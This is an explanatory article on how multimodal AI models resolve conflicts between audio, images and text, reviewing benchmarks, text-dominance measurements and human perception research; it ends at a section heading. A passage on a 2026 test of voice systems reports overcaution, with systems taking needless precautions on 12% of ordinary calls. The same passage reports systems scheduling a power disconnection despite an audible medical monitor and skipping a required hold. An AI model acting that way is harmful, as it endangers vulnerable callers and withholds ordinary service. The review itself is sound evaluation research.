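# How multimodal AI models handle contradictory inputs, and what this means for relying on them

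## What it means for inputs to contradict each other

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, sound or video. Researchers call each kind a modality, and they call a model that handles text, vision and sound together omni-modal. The inputs usually fit together, such as a photograph and a question about it or a recording and its transcript, but they can conflict. Suppose a doctor dictates a dose of five milligrams, and the software attaches the patient's chart, which lists three milligrams. A nurse then asks the model for the dose. The inputs support two different answers, and the nurse can give only one of the doses.

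Two inputs conflict when they support different answers to the same question. If a patient's chart records last week's dose and the doctor has just raised it, both inputs are accurate, and they conflict only over what the patient should get now. Such conflicts arise easily in ordinary use. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) gives two examples. A user may correct a misunderstanding aloud while the conversation history keeps the earlier error, or software may retrieve a record that disagrees with what the user has just said.

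### How a picture or a recording reaches a language model

Most multimodal models are built around a language model, which works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary. It has no stored vectors for pixels or sound waves, so an encoder, a network trained to extract features from images or audio, first turns them into vectors. An adapter then converts those vectors to the size the language model expects.

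Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built one of the simplest versions, an open model called LLaVA, in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of features $Z$, and its adapter multiplies them by a single matrix $W$ to give the language model $H = WZ$. Each vector in $H$ is the same length as a word vector and joins the same sequence as the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a tutorial on vision-language models, describes the result as a short run of "visual words". In the stage that set $W$, Liu and colleagues trained only that matrix, on about 595,000 captioned images. Because captions describe their images, this stage gives a model little practice with disagreement between image and text.

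Sound goes through a similar process with more steps. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes these steps for an omni-modal model. The software resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, cuts it into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and computes the energy in 128 frequency bands for each window. The encoder then shortens this series sixteenfold, leaving one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of sound. The rate is a design choice, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes an encoder that produces 25 vectors a second, followed by a two-layer adapter. A three-second dictation would occupy about 19 positions in the first model's sequence and 75 in the second's.

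The older arrangement, a cascade, converts the speech to text and then reasons over text alone. In a cascade, the doctor's "five" and the chart's "three" would both be text. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) points out that feeding in the audio itself gives the model acoustic detail that a transcript discards. The model then also has to weigh a written number against a few vectors representing sound.

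Inside the language model, attention lets the computation at each position use the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the content of both positions. So the computation at the nurse's word "dose" can use information from both the chart and the recording.

A multimodal model's architecture does not mark vectors as reliable or doubtful. The input sequence can include time stamps, and a prompt can warn about one of the sources, but any other basis for favoring one source over another has to come from training.

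### What can conflict with what

In the dose case, two supplied sources contradict each other, which is the situation Billa tests. Each item in his benchmark pairs a short recording with a transcript in which he has changed exactly one element. For example, "three cats" becomes "five cats", "is open" becomes "is not open", or "morning" becomes "evening". The model then answers a question about that element by choosing between two options, and its choice shows which source it followed.

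A different problem arises when the question itself contains a false claim. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a surfing dog, with no ball in it, and the question "What color is the ball?" A model that replies "green" has accepted the false premise, when it should have said that the image doesn't contain a ball. The paper sorts such cases by what the text gets wrong. In an object conflict, the text mentions something that is absent from the image. In an attribute conflict, it describes a green apple as red, and in a relationship conflict, it says the cat is on the table when the cat is on the floor. The paper's general definition of a conflict, that the information in the image differs from the information in the text, is too broad to be useful without these three types, because a picture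 and a question nearly always carry different information.

A source can also conflict with a model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and can use to answer without any supplied evidence. For example, if a model is asked the colour of a blue strawberry in a photograph, the picture conflicts with what the model has learned about strawberries. Billa distinguishes this from his own subject, which is conflict between two outside sources that are both supplied with the request.

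In practice, these kinds of contradiction can occur together. Suppose three milligrams is also the usual dose of the drug. If the model answers "three", it may have followed the chart or relied on what it learned about the drug, and the answer alone doesn't show which. A swap test can distinguish the two by changing the chart to seven milligrams, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the answer changes to seven. Billa's cat example avoids much of this problem because training gives a model little reason to expect five cats rather than three.

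Conflict also differs from missing and noisy input, although all three can lead to the same wrong answer. In a clean conflict, each source gives a clear answer on its own. If the chart lists no dose, the input is missing and there is nothing to reconcile. If a trolley rattles over the doctor's voice, the input is noisy. The recording then supports "five" and "nine" about equally, and on its own should leave the model unsure which was said.

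Experimenters therefore need controls. Billa runs every model on the recording alone, on the transcript alone, and on an aligned input in which the two agree. The first two give the single-input accuracy for each source. If a model reliably picks "five" from the recording alone but switches to "three" when the chart appears, misrecognized speech doesn't explain the switch. Without that control, a test of conflict could be measuring speech recognition instead. Conflict and noise can't always be fully separated, because sources vary in clarity, and a slightly muffled "five" paired with a clear "three" involves some of both.

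### What a model can do about it

When the recording and the chart give different doses, a model can use one and not mention the other. It can combine them, by giving a range or inventing an explanation in which both are correct. It can report the disagreement. Or it can abstain, by declining to answer or asking for clarification. The first behavior is the most awkward for a user, because the answer "three milligrams" looks the same whether or not the sources agreed.

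Which of these is right depends on whether there is a designated source, meaning an input that the user or the task says to follow. Billa's prompt designates the audio by warning that the transcript may be incorrect and telling the model to answer from what it hears. A model that then answers from the transcript is wrong, and researchers call a tendency to do so text dominance. However, his format offers only the two rival answers, so a model cannot get credit for following the audio and also mentioning the discrepancy, which would be the better reply in a hospital.

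When a task designates one source, the correct answer is the one that matches that source, even if the source is wrong. If the task is to write down what the doctor said, "five" is correct even if the doctor misspoke and five milligrams would harm the patient. If the task is to find the correct dose, neither source can be assumed right, so the model should report the disagreement and ask for someone to check it. Questions about a picture usually designate the picture implicitly, so in the surfing dog example the model should reject the question's premise rather than compromise. Likewise, a model should say "blue" when asked about the strawberry in the photograph and "red" when asked about strawberries in general.

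Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study conflicts with no designated source in *Tri-PvP*. They give omni-modal models an image, a sound and a text that each point to something different, such as three different animals. They balance the labels so that no modality is more reliable than another, and they avoid phrasings such as "what do you see", which would implicitly designate a source. They also leave the questions open-ended, on the grounds that offering "the inputs conflict" as an answer option would prompt models to notice the conflict.

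Piao and colleagues sort the replies under eight labels. Three are for replies that match a single input, and three are for replies that match a pair. Another, which they call hallucination, is for replies that match none of the inputs and do not acknowledge the conflict. The last is for replies that acknowledge the conflict or list all three contents without picking one, which they count as the appropriate behaviour. The argument for that is sound because they equalised the sources so carefully, and they grant that outside the benchmark the proper weighting may depend on signal quality, the reliability of each source and the task. However, the last label combines two different behaviours, since a model that lists a cat, a dog and a horse may have noticed no conflict and taken the request to be about three animals.

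### When averaging works and when it fails

There is a classical answer to the question of how to combine two measurements that disagree, and it is worth having because it shows what is missing in the dose case. Suppose a camera and a microphone both estimate the direction of a speaker. Their readings are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations (typical sizes of error) $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. Among weighted averages, the one with the smallest expected squared error is

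$$\hat{s} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

Each weight is proportional to one over the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the camera reads 10° with a standard deviation of 2°, and the microphone 16° with a standard deviation of 4°. The variances are 4 and 16, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 16 = 11.2°. Its standard deviation is about 1.8°, slightly lower than the camera's. People judging the height of a ridge by sight and touch together come close to this rule, and they rely more on touch as the view gets worse.

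Now let the microphone read 40°. The same weights give 16°. But the two readings differ by 30°, and the standard deviation of a difference between such readings is $\sqrt{4 + 16}$, about 4.5°, so they lie 6.7 standard deviations apart. Chance errors almost never do that. The likelier story is that the camera has found one person and the microphone another, in which case there is probably nobody at 16°. The formula gives no warning of this, since its stated error of 1.8° depends only on the two variances and stays the same however far apart the readings are. (With three or more sensors engineers can let a majority outvote the odd one, but two sources have no majority.)

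What the rule takes for granted is that both readings have the same cause. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, turned that assumption into something to be estimated. Their ideal observer first computes the probability $p$ that a sight and a sound come from one source, given how far apart they seem and how common shared sources are. It then sets the estimate for the sound to

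$$\hat{s}_A = p\,\hat{s}_{\text{fused}} + (1-p)\,\hat{s}_{A\text{ alone}}.$$

In a simplified version with the numbers above, one source and two sources are equally likely beforehand, and a source is equally likely to be anywhere across 180°. With readings of 10° and 16°, the probability of a common source is about 87%, and the estimate for the sound is 11.8°, close to the fused value. With readings of 10° and 40°, the probability drops to about three in a billion, and the estimate for the sound stays at 40°.

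Körding and colleagues compared their causal model with the responses of nineteen people who pressed buttons to report where a brief flash and burst of noise had come from. Vision was far more precise than hearing in this task, with standard deviations of about 2° and 9°, so a rule that always fused the two signals (forced fusion) would have put about 95% of the weight on the flash. But the flash influenced where people located the sound less as the distance between the two grew. The causal model explained 97% of the variance in the responses, while forced fusion explained 56%. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* reviews later behavioural work that finds the same gradual shift from merging signals to keeping them separate.

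Conflicting doses are harder to reconcile than conflicting directions for a voice. Averaging works for directions because a camera's errors are usually small, so the truth tends to lie near the readings and often between them. A wrong chart entry can be far from the right one, and averaging three and five milligrams gives four, a dose that nobody said or wrote. Averaging can't be applied to "is open" and "is not open", which have no midpoint.

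A system can combine the support for each candidate. Suppose the recording, given how well the system usually hears, favours "five" over "three" by 9 to 1, and the chart, given how often charts are right, favours "three" by 4 to 1. If the two sources err independently and have a common cause, meaning that they describe the same order, then "five" is favoured by 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. This selects one of the candidates, and the remaining 31% chance that "three" is correct is a reason to ask. If the doctor has just changed the dose, the chart is not evidence about the new one, so no weighting of the two sources will help.

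People merge conflicting information from their senses without noticing, sometimes into a category that neither sense supplied. In *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, McGurk and MacDonald (1976) dubbed the syllable "ba" onto film of a woman mouthing "ga", and adults reported hearing "da". When they heard only the soundtrack, they correctly reported "ba". In a retrospective, *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, MacDonald (2017) recalls that he and McGurk experienced the illusion too, and thought the technician had made a mistake in the dubbing until McGurk listened with his eyes closed. People who experienced the illusion continued to experience it after someone had pointed it out.

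The McGurk effect varies in strength. MacDonald reports that the rate of illusory responses in the first study, in 1976, ranged from 98% in adults down to about 50% in children. In *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017) tested 60 people with recordings of a single talker. When people heard "ba" and saw "ga", they answered "da" on 40% of trials and "ba" on 57%. When the pairing was reversed, they answered "ga", the syllable they heard, on 96% of trials. However, they could only choose "ba", "da" or "ga", so they could not report mixtures such as "gaba", as many listeners had in 1976.

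Magnotti and Beauchamp use the same idea of inferred causes to explain the asymmetry. In their model, "da" lies between "ba" and "ga" in a space of sounds and lip movements, so fusion happens before the listener settles on a syllable. A version that always fused the two inputs predicted "da" on more than 99% of the original trials. A version that also weighed the chance that the voice and lips belonged to different talkers predicted "da" on 49%, much closer to what people reported, and predicted "ga" on 97% of trials with the reversed pairing. *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants* notes that adults can often tell when voice and lips are out of sync, and are then less likely to fuse them.

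## When written text contradicts a recording

In the McGurk experiments, people combined a spoken syllable and a face mouthing a different one into a third syllable. Billa's benchmark, ALME, doesn't allow a blended answer, because each question offers only two choices, one matching the recording and one matching the altered transcript.

### How ALME measures text dominance

Billa took clips of 1.5 to 8 seconds from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings. Software searched the transcripts for a number, a negation, an adjective or a time expression and changed it, so that "his three daughters" became "his two daughters". A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote a question about the changed element ("How many daughters?") with the two answers in random order. This produced 57,602 items in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. Native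 speakers checked 40 items in each of three languages and accepted 97.5% of the English ones, 92.5% of the Japanese and 90% of the Portuguese, so a small share is probably faulty.

The prompt warns against the transcript and designates the recording, so any answer that matches the transcript is a mistake. If $T$ answers match the transcript and $A$ match the recording, the text dominance ratio is

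$$\text{TDR} = \frac{T}{T + A}.$$

The score is the percentage of usable answers that match the transcript, so a model that always follows the recording scores 0% and one that always follows the transcript scores 100%. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave about 998 usable answers per 1,000 trials. About 166 of those matched the transcript and 832 matched the recording, for a score of 16.6%. Qwen2-Audio, a small open model from Alibaba, gave about 989 usable answers per 1,000 trials, of which 625 matched the transcript and 364 matched the recording, for a score of 63.2%.

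Billa also tested the audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Ultravox, a small open model from Fixie AI. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Ratio, all languages | Ratio, English | Ratio, Chinese | Accuracy, recording alone | Accuracy, transcript alone | Accuracy, aligned input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.6 | 8.1 | 31.8 | 97.2 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 11.3 | 42.8 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
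| Ultravox | 48.8 | 39.2 | 57.6 | 82.2 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 63.2 | 69.2 | 56.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

Some of these mistakes would occur even if a model ignored the transcript. With only two options, a model that mishears "three" picks "two", the transcript's answer. Each model's error rate on the recording alone gives a rough estimate of how often that would happen. Gemini got 2.8% of the questions wrong from the recording alone, so mishearing would produce a ratio of about 3%, far below the observed 16.6%. For Qwen2-Audio, mishearing would produce about 22%, compared with the observed 63.2%. The gap is large for all four models, but the open models' results are weaker evidence because those models also got about a fifth of the questions wrong from the transcript alone.

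Differences in how accurately models understand speech do not easily explain why they follow text more often in one language than another. Gemini followed the transcript about four times as often in Chinese as in English, though its accuracy from the recording alone was similar, at 96.2% in Chinese and 97.7% in English. Accuracy probably explains more for GPT-4o, which dropped from 96.3% in English to 86.0% in Chinese when given only the recording. Qwen2-Audio, by contrast, followed text more often in English. Billa speculates that its training data may differ.

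All four models followed the transcript most often when the edit added a negation, such as changing "passengers can catch" to "passengers cannot catch". Gemini's ratio was 29.2% for these items and 11.6% for changed adjectives. One possible reason is that the recording has no word that conflicts with the added "not", so the model has to rely on the word's absence.

### Replacing the recording with text

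A model could also do badly on this test because it is poor at obeying a warning about one of two sources, whatever their format. To check this, Billa replaced each recording with a transcript made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Gemini and GPT-4o then received two conflicting transcripts with the same cues about which one to trust. Gemini's ratio fell from 16.6% to 1.6%, and GPT-4o's from 23.2% to 0.9%, so both models obeyed the warning almost perfectly when both sources were text.

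The comparison isn't exact, because Billa kept only the 53,747 items on which Whisper got the key word right, and the other 3,855 may have had unclear recordings. But those items can't account for the gap. Even if Gemini had followed the transcript on all of them, its ratio on the remaining items would still be about 10.6%, more than six times the text-only figure.

Poor speech recognition is therefore not the main cause, at least for these two models. Gemini answered more questions correctly from recordings (97.2%) than from Whisper's transcripts (93.9%), and in Arabic the difference was 13 points. Billa also replaced all the human speech with synthetic voices, which removed much of the variation in accent and fluency. GPT-4o's ratio then fell to 19.0%, Gemini's barely changed, and the two open models' ratios rose slightly.

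*Beyond Text Following* (2026) reports a similar check on audio-language models that keeps the recording and removes only the misleading text. The models gave the recording's answer on 18.0% of items with the text and on 76.6% of the same items without it. On 64.1% of the items, the model favored the recording's answer without the text but the text's answer with it, which means the text displaced a right answer that the model had available.

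Billa argues that the models can extract information from sound but can't weigh it against text as easily as they weigh one text against another. He calls this ease of weighing "arbitration accessibility". His account describes the results fairly but doesn't explain why sound should be harder to use, and he grants that his experiments can't separate the effect of mostly textual training data from that of the architecture.

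A cascade would have done better on these questions than the models that processed the audio directly. If every item that Whisper got wrong led to a wrong answer, a cascade of Whisper and Gemini would be wrong on about 8% of the conflicts, compared with 16.6% for Gemini with the recording. This advantage holds only for questions about which words someone said.

### What the warning says

If the models can follow a warning about text, a stronger warning might also help with sound. Billa reran Gemini on 14,369 English and Japanese items with four prompts. The table gives the ratio for each prompt as a percentage.

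| What the prompt says | English | Japanese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcript may contain errors; answer from what you hear | 8.1 | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| The transcript is deliberately corrupted | 2.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Completely ignore the transcript | 3.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| The transcript may contain errors; transcribe the audio first, then answer from your transcription | 19.2 | 47.4 | 33.0 |

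In the abstract, Billa reports an 80% reduction for the second prompt and a 14% increase for the fourth, but these figures are on different scales. The reduction is relative, from 19.0% to 3.8%, while the increase is 14 percentage points, or about 74% in relative terms.

The "deliberately corrupted" prompt was the most effective, and Billa recommends it as something developers can use immediately. But in his test the model could benefit from it without using the recording. If the prompt says the transcript was altered and the question offers "three" and "two", the model can pick the one the transcript doesn't contain. Running the same prompt with a silent recording would show how much of the gain comes from elimination. The warning would also usually be false in practice, because most transcripts and records are mostly right. Billa's figures for these prompts come only from conflicting items,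 so they don't show how much accuracy the model would lose by discounting a correct transcript.

The result for transcribing first is surprising, since writing down what it hears should make the model use the recording more. Billa thinks that it strengthens the model's reliance on text, perhaps because a model that has been given a faulty transcript may copy its errors. But the prompt's wording also differs from the baseline. It omits the instruction to answer from what the model hears, and it includes a request for an answer "based on your transcription" when the prompt already contains another transcript. Some of the 14 points could come from these differences.

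### What retraining changes

Billa also retrained Ultravox in two ways to find out which part of the model matters. In one run he updated only the adapter. In the other he left the adapter unchanged and updated the language model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Both runs used altered numbers and adjectives, with equal shares of conflicting and aligned examples. He then tested the retrained models on altered negations and times, which were not in the training data.

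Adapter training raised the text dominance ratio from 49.4% to 75.9%, and LoRA lowered it to 25.5%. Billa concludes that text dominance depends more on the language model than on the components that process audio.

The other scores make this less clear. Accuracy from the recording alone fell from 80.1% to 53.8% after adapter training and to 56.3% after LoRA, when guessing would give 50%. So after LoRA the model could barely answer from a recording alone, yet it picked the recording's answer in about three out of four conflicts. Perhaps it had come to need a transcript as a guide to what to listen for, since every training example included one. Or it may have learned a shortcut. Billa's test prompts include a warning only when the transcript is wrong. If the training prompts did the same, the model could score well by rejecting the transcript's answer whenever the warning appeared.

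LoRA also helped more in English, where it cut the ratio from 37.4% to 7.6%, than in Chinese, where the ratio fell only from 56.9% to 49.8%.

### Written descriptions of sounds

An earlier benchmark had much more extreme results. *When Audio and Text Disagree* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced MCR-Bench, which has 3,000 items about everyday sounds, emotions in speech, and vocal sounds such as coughs. The models received each recording with a written description that was accurate, contradictory or irrelevant. If the question was "Are people speaking?" and the recording contained voices, the contradictory description would be "There are no people speaking." On the questions about everyday sounds, Qwen2-Audio scored 87.5% from the recording alone and 1.5% with a contradictory description.

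Their main measure, the text influence rate, is different from Billa's ratio. It starts with the questions that a model answers correctly from the recording alone, and gives the share of those answers that become wrong when the contradictory text is present. For example, Qwen-Audio-Chat, an older Alibaba model, got 87.8% of the sound questions right from the recording, or 878 in 1,000. Its rate was 98.3%, so about 863 of the 878 became wrong. (The formula printed in the paper divides by all items, but that can't be what the authors calculated, because 878 correct answers could never give a rate above 87.8%.)

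The two measures treat mishearing differently. Suppose a model hears "three" as "two" and the transcript also says "two". Billa's ratio counts this as following the text, while the text influence rate leaves it out because the model was wrong before the text was added. But the text influence rate counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, even if the wrong answer doesn't match the text.

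Qwen2-Audio had a text influence rate of 98.3% on the sound questions and a ratio of 63.2% in ALME. The different measures can't explain the whole gap, since the model got 98.5% of the contradicted sound questions wrong. The prompts probably matter a good deal. Billa tells the model to answer from the audio, whereas Wang and colleagues say that the description may be accurate, inaccurate or irrelevant and leave the model to use its discretion. Their descriptions also contain an explicit answer to the question. Neither number should be treated as a fixed property of the model.

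Contradictory text affected Audio-Flamingo2 less than the other models on the sound questions, where it scored 68.0% from the recording alone and 35.3% with the text added. Its accuracy on vocal sounds, however, fell from 30.0% to 1.3%. On emotion, six of the seven models scored 0.1% or less with contradictory text. The emotion results are weaker evidence of a preference for text, because no model recognized more than half of the emotions from the recording alone.

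Captions from unrelated recordings also lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on the sound questions, from 87.5% to 75.5%. Those captions didn't suggest a rival answer, so part of the problem may be that irrelevant text distracts the model.

Prompts helped less here than in Billa's test. Wang and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio that it might tend to trust text over audio and should try to avoid this. In the body of the paper, they report that accuracy with contradictory text rose from 1.5% to 17.4%, but their results table gives 6.9%.

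Training on 1,000 mismatched examples from the sound and emotion tasks worked better, raising accuracy with contradictory text to 42.1% and 43.8%. On vocal sounds, which the training left out, it rose only from 11.8% to 17.7%. Billa's training carried over to new kinds of edit within the same task, but the result on vocal sounds suggests that training carries over less easily to a new task.

### When the voice contradicts the words

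The words and tone in a recording can also conflict, as when someone says "wonderful" in a bitter voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use the emotion in the voice or in the words. In part of its benchmark, LISTEN, actors say a neutral sentence such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry, sad or happy voice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right emotion in 34.9% of these recordings, compared with 16.9% for always guessing the most common emotion. Adding the transcript raised its score to 41.7%, but the score of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open omni-modal model, fell from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcripts were correct but unemotional, so even correct text can interfere with how a model interprets a voice.

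LISTEN also includes sarcastic lines from television, where the words and the voice clash directly. This part has only 381 questions. The models scored between 36.0% and 42.6% when given both the recording and the transcript, while always picking the most common label would score 39.0%. These scores are too close to that baseline to show which source the models rely on more.

Unlike their errors with spoken words in ALME, models' errors with emotion seem to come partly from failing to detect it in the audio. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that models performed at chance when only the voice expressed pain, and nearly perfectly when the speaker put the pain into words.

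When spoken words make a false claim about the speaker's voice, models tend to accept the claim. In *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026) used synthetic speech whose words misdescribe features such as the speaker's age, pitch or speed. The audio version of GPT-4o gave answers that fit the voice on 8.6% of the items and the words on 77.8%.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Billa's test on the leading audio models of late 2026. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, reused his items with synthetic speech, but again on Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They found that Qwen2-Audio's preference for text largely disappeared when the recording came after the transcript, whereas Billa had always put the recording first. Developers have since released several newer versions. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over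 from Text to Speech?* (2026) covers Qwen3.8 Omni and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it tests spoken conversation without conflicting sources. Billa's percentages may be too high for models like these.

These results may also be a poor guide to everyday use, whatever the model. Ordinary prompts don't warn that the transcript may be wrong, so text dominance could be worse. But in an ordinary conversation the model can point out the discrepancy instead of having to choose between Billa's two options. His edits are also arbitrary, whereas a real record is often wrong for a reason the model might be able to work out, such as an old date.

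The evidence on newer systems comes from conflicts inside the recording. Wang, Li and Yoshino (2026), in *One Waveform, Two Stories*, mixed a spoken claim into recordings of everyday sounds, so that a voice might mention a siren while a dog barked. They tested five open models, including Qwen3-Omni. Accuracy at identifying the sound was 24.8 to 46.5 points lower when the claim was false than when it was compatible with the sound. This gap somewhat overstates the harm, since a true claim can give the answer away. But the models also made errors about the order of two sounds when the speech came after both and so couldn't have drowned them out. Models can therefore rely on words over other evidence even when the words are spoken, and text dominance may be partly a bias toward language in any form.

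*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) is the broadest test of commercial systems, covering 28 voice systems in September 2026. Mangla kept the caller's words fixed and changed only how they sounded or what was audible behind them, in ways that changed the correct action. When the sound made caution necessary, the systems still carried out the routine request on 41% of calls, compared with 58% for a pipeline that read only a transcript. Hearing the caller therefore helped, but not enough. The systems also took needless precautions on 12% of ordinary calls. The clips are a weak point of the study because an automatic judge approved most of them, and it agreed with people on only a third of the 61 clips where Mangla compared the two.

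In one of Mangla's scenarios, a caller agrees to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked what they could hear. Three scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the hold that the rules for utilities require. Across all the scenarios, he estimates that perfect hearing would raise these four systems' scores by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and perfect decisions about what they heard would raise them by 0.28.

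## When written text contradicts an image, and why order matters

Unlike a recording of speech, a photograph usually contains no words, so a model has to work out the answer from what the picture shows, while a written description can state an answer outright. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text together, and concluded that such models have "blind faith in text". Later studies agree that many models follow the text too often, but also show that the result depends heavily on where the text appears in the prompt.

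### The claim of blind faith

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions about images: 1,000 each about everyday photographs, scanned documents and mathematical figures, and 2,500 about which brand a web page belonged to. For the first three sets, GPT-4o wrote a true description that supported the right answer and a false one that supported a wrong answer. If a photograph showed green peppers on a pizza, for example, the false description mentioned green broccoli. A third version was an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. A sentence before each text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

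Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone, and from both. The researchers then kept the questions on which the two single-source answers differed. If $T$ of the combined answers match the text-only answer and $I$ match the image-only answer, the text preference ratio is

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{T}{T + I}.$$

This measure compares the model's answers with those it gave from each source, so a misread picture doesn't count as following the text. Billa's text dominance ratio for speech instead compares answers with the actual content of each source.

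The table gives percentages for the everyday photographs. The proprietary models are versions from 2024.

| Model | Accuracy, image alone | Accuracy, false text added | Ratio, false text | Ratio, true text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 89.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 88.3 |
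| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 13.2 |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B can fairly be said to follow text blindly, since it followed false text as often as true text. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o followed the text far more often when it was true, so they were using the picture to judge the description at least some of the time. Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy.

Qwen2-VL-7B has a low ratio, yet false text lowered its accuracy by 35 points. The ratio leaves out any answer that matches neither single-source answer word for word, and this model probably gave many of those. Its accuracy rose to 92.8% with true text, which is hard to reconcile with following true text only 13% of the time.

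The size of the effect also varied with the task. With false text, GPT-4o's ratio was 49.0% on the mathematical figures and 18.0% on the documents. From the image alone, it answered 58.9% of the mathematical questions and 85.0% of the document questions correctly, so the difference in ratios may be due more to difficulty than to a general tendency to follow text. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern within the photographs, where models tended to follow whichever source they answered from more confidently when given it alone.

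The brand questions matter in practice because software that detects phishing may read both a screenshot of a page and the page's code. When the researchers inserted an invented brand name into the code, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed it less than 1% of the time, while Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%. The test doesn't fully separate picture from text, because the real brand name could remain in the code beside the invented one, and a screenshot usually has the brand written on it too. Unrelated text caused an even larger drop in one case. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.3% when the code was replaced with Wikipedia sentences that named no rival brand.

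Two simple remedies had limited effects. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Enlarging LLaVA-NeXT from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters lowered its ratio with false text from 85.5% to 67.6%.

As a possible cause, Deng and colleagues point to the training data, which contains far more plain text than text with images. Suppose a model trains on $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal ones. They derive an upper bound on its expected error for multimodal inputs, and the bound contains the term

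$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ measures how far the model's errors on the two kinds of data can differ. The bound for plain text has $M$ in the numerator instead. With nine text-only examples for each multimodal one, the two fractions are 0.9 and 0.1. But an upper bound says how large an error could be, which may be far above what it is. A model could also be worse at multimodal inputs in general and still have no preference for text when it gets both. The derivation makes the explanation plausible and doesn't establish it.

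### Preference when both sources are clear

Testing whether models prefer text or images requires pictures and descriptions that every model can understand, so that a preference isn't confused with difficulty understanding one of them. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a set, called MC², with 2,000 photographs, each paired with a false description that fits the rest of the scene. Weak models screened the items, three people checked each one, and every tested model scored above 95% when given only the photograph or only the description. Each question offered two answers, and each model saw it twice, with the answers in opposite order. Items didn't count for a model if its answer changed.

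Their measure, the vision ratio, is the share of the remaining answers that match the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 13.4%, and most of the roughly twenty models also scored below 50%. The exceptions were two newer families of open models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. On a sample of 100 items, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the picture 56.3% of the time and InternVL3-14B 52.3%. Within a family, larger models followed the picture more often. So by this test, a preference for text is a common but not a fixed feature of models that join an image encoder to a language model.

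Zhang and colleagues also lowered the quality of one source at a time. Noise in the image moved answers towards the text, and spelling and grammar mistakes in the text moved them towards the image, even though the models could still interpret the damaged source when given it alone. This resembles sensibly favouring the more reliable source, except that a typing mistake is poor evidence that a description is false.

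Telling a model about the conflict helped more here than in *Words or Vision*. When the prompt said that the sources disagreed and that the model should go by the picture, the share of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers that matched the picture rose from 15.3% to 32.3%, but two thirds of its answers still did not follow the instruction. The prompt in that experiment put the picture first and the text second, directly before the question, which is the less favourable order for the picture.

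Software often collects the evidence itself by searching a store of documents and pasting what it finds into the prompt. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, tested four open models in this setting with CMC-Bench, which has 3,768 items built from questions about charts and college subjects. The image, the text, both or neither supported the correct answer. Accuracy was 17 to 46 percentage points lower with conflicting evidence than with aligned evidence. Models that tended to favour text were especially inaccurate when only the image was correct.

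Catapang also separated abstentions from unsupported answers, which a single hallucination score would combine. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while on 51.9% of them Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported. A user can act on an abstention, so a drop in accuracy overstates the harm when a model abstains.

### Swapping the two sources

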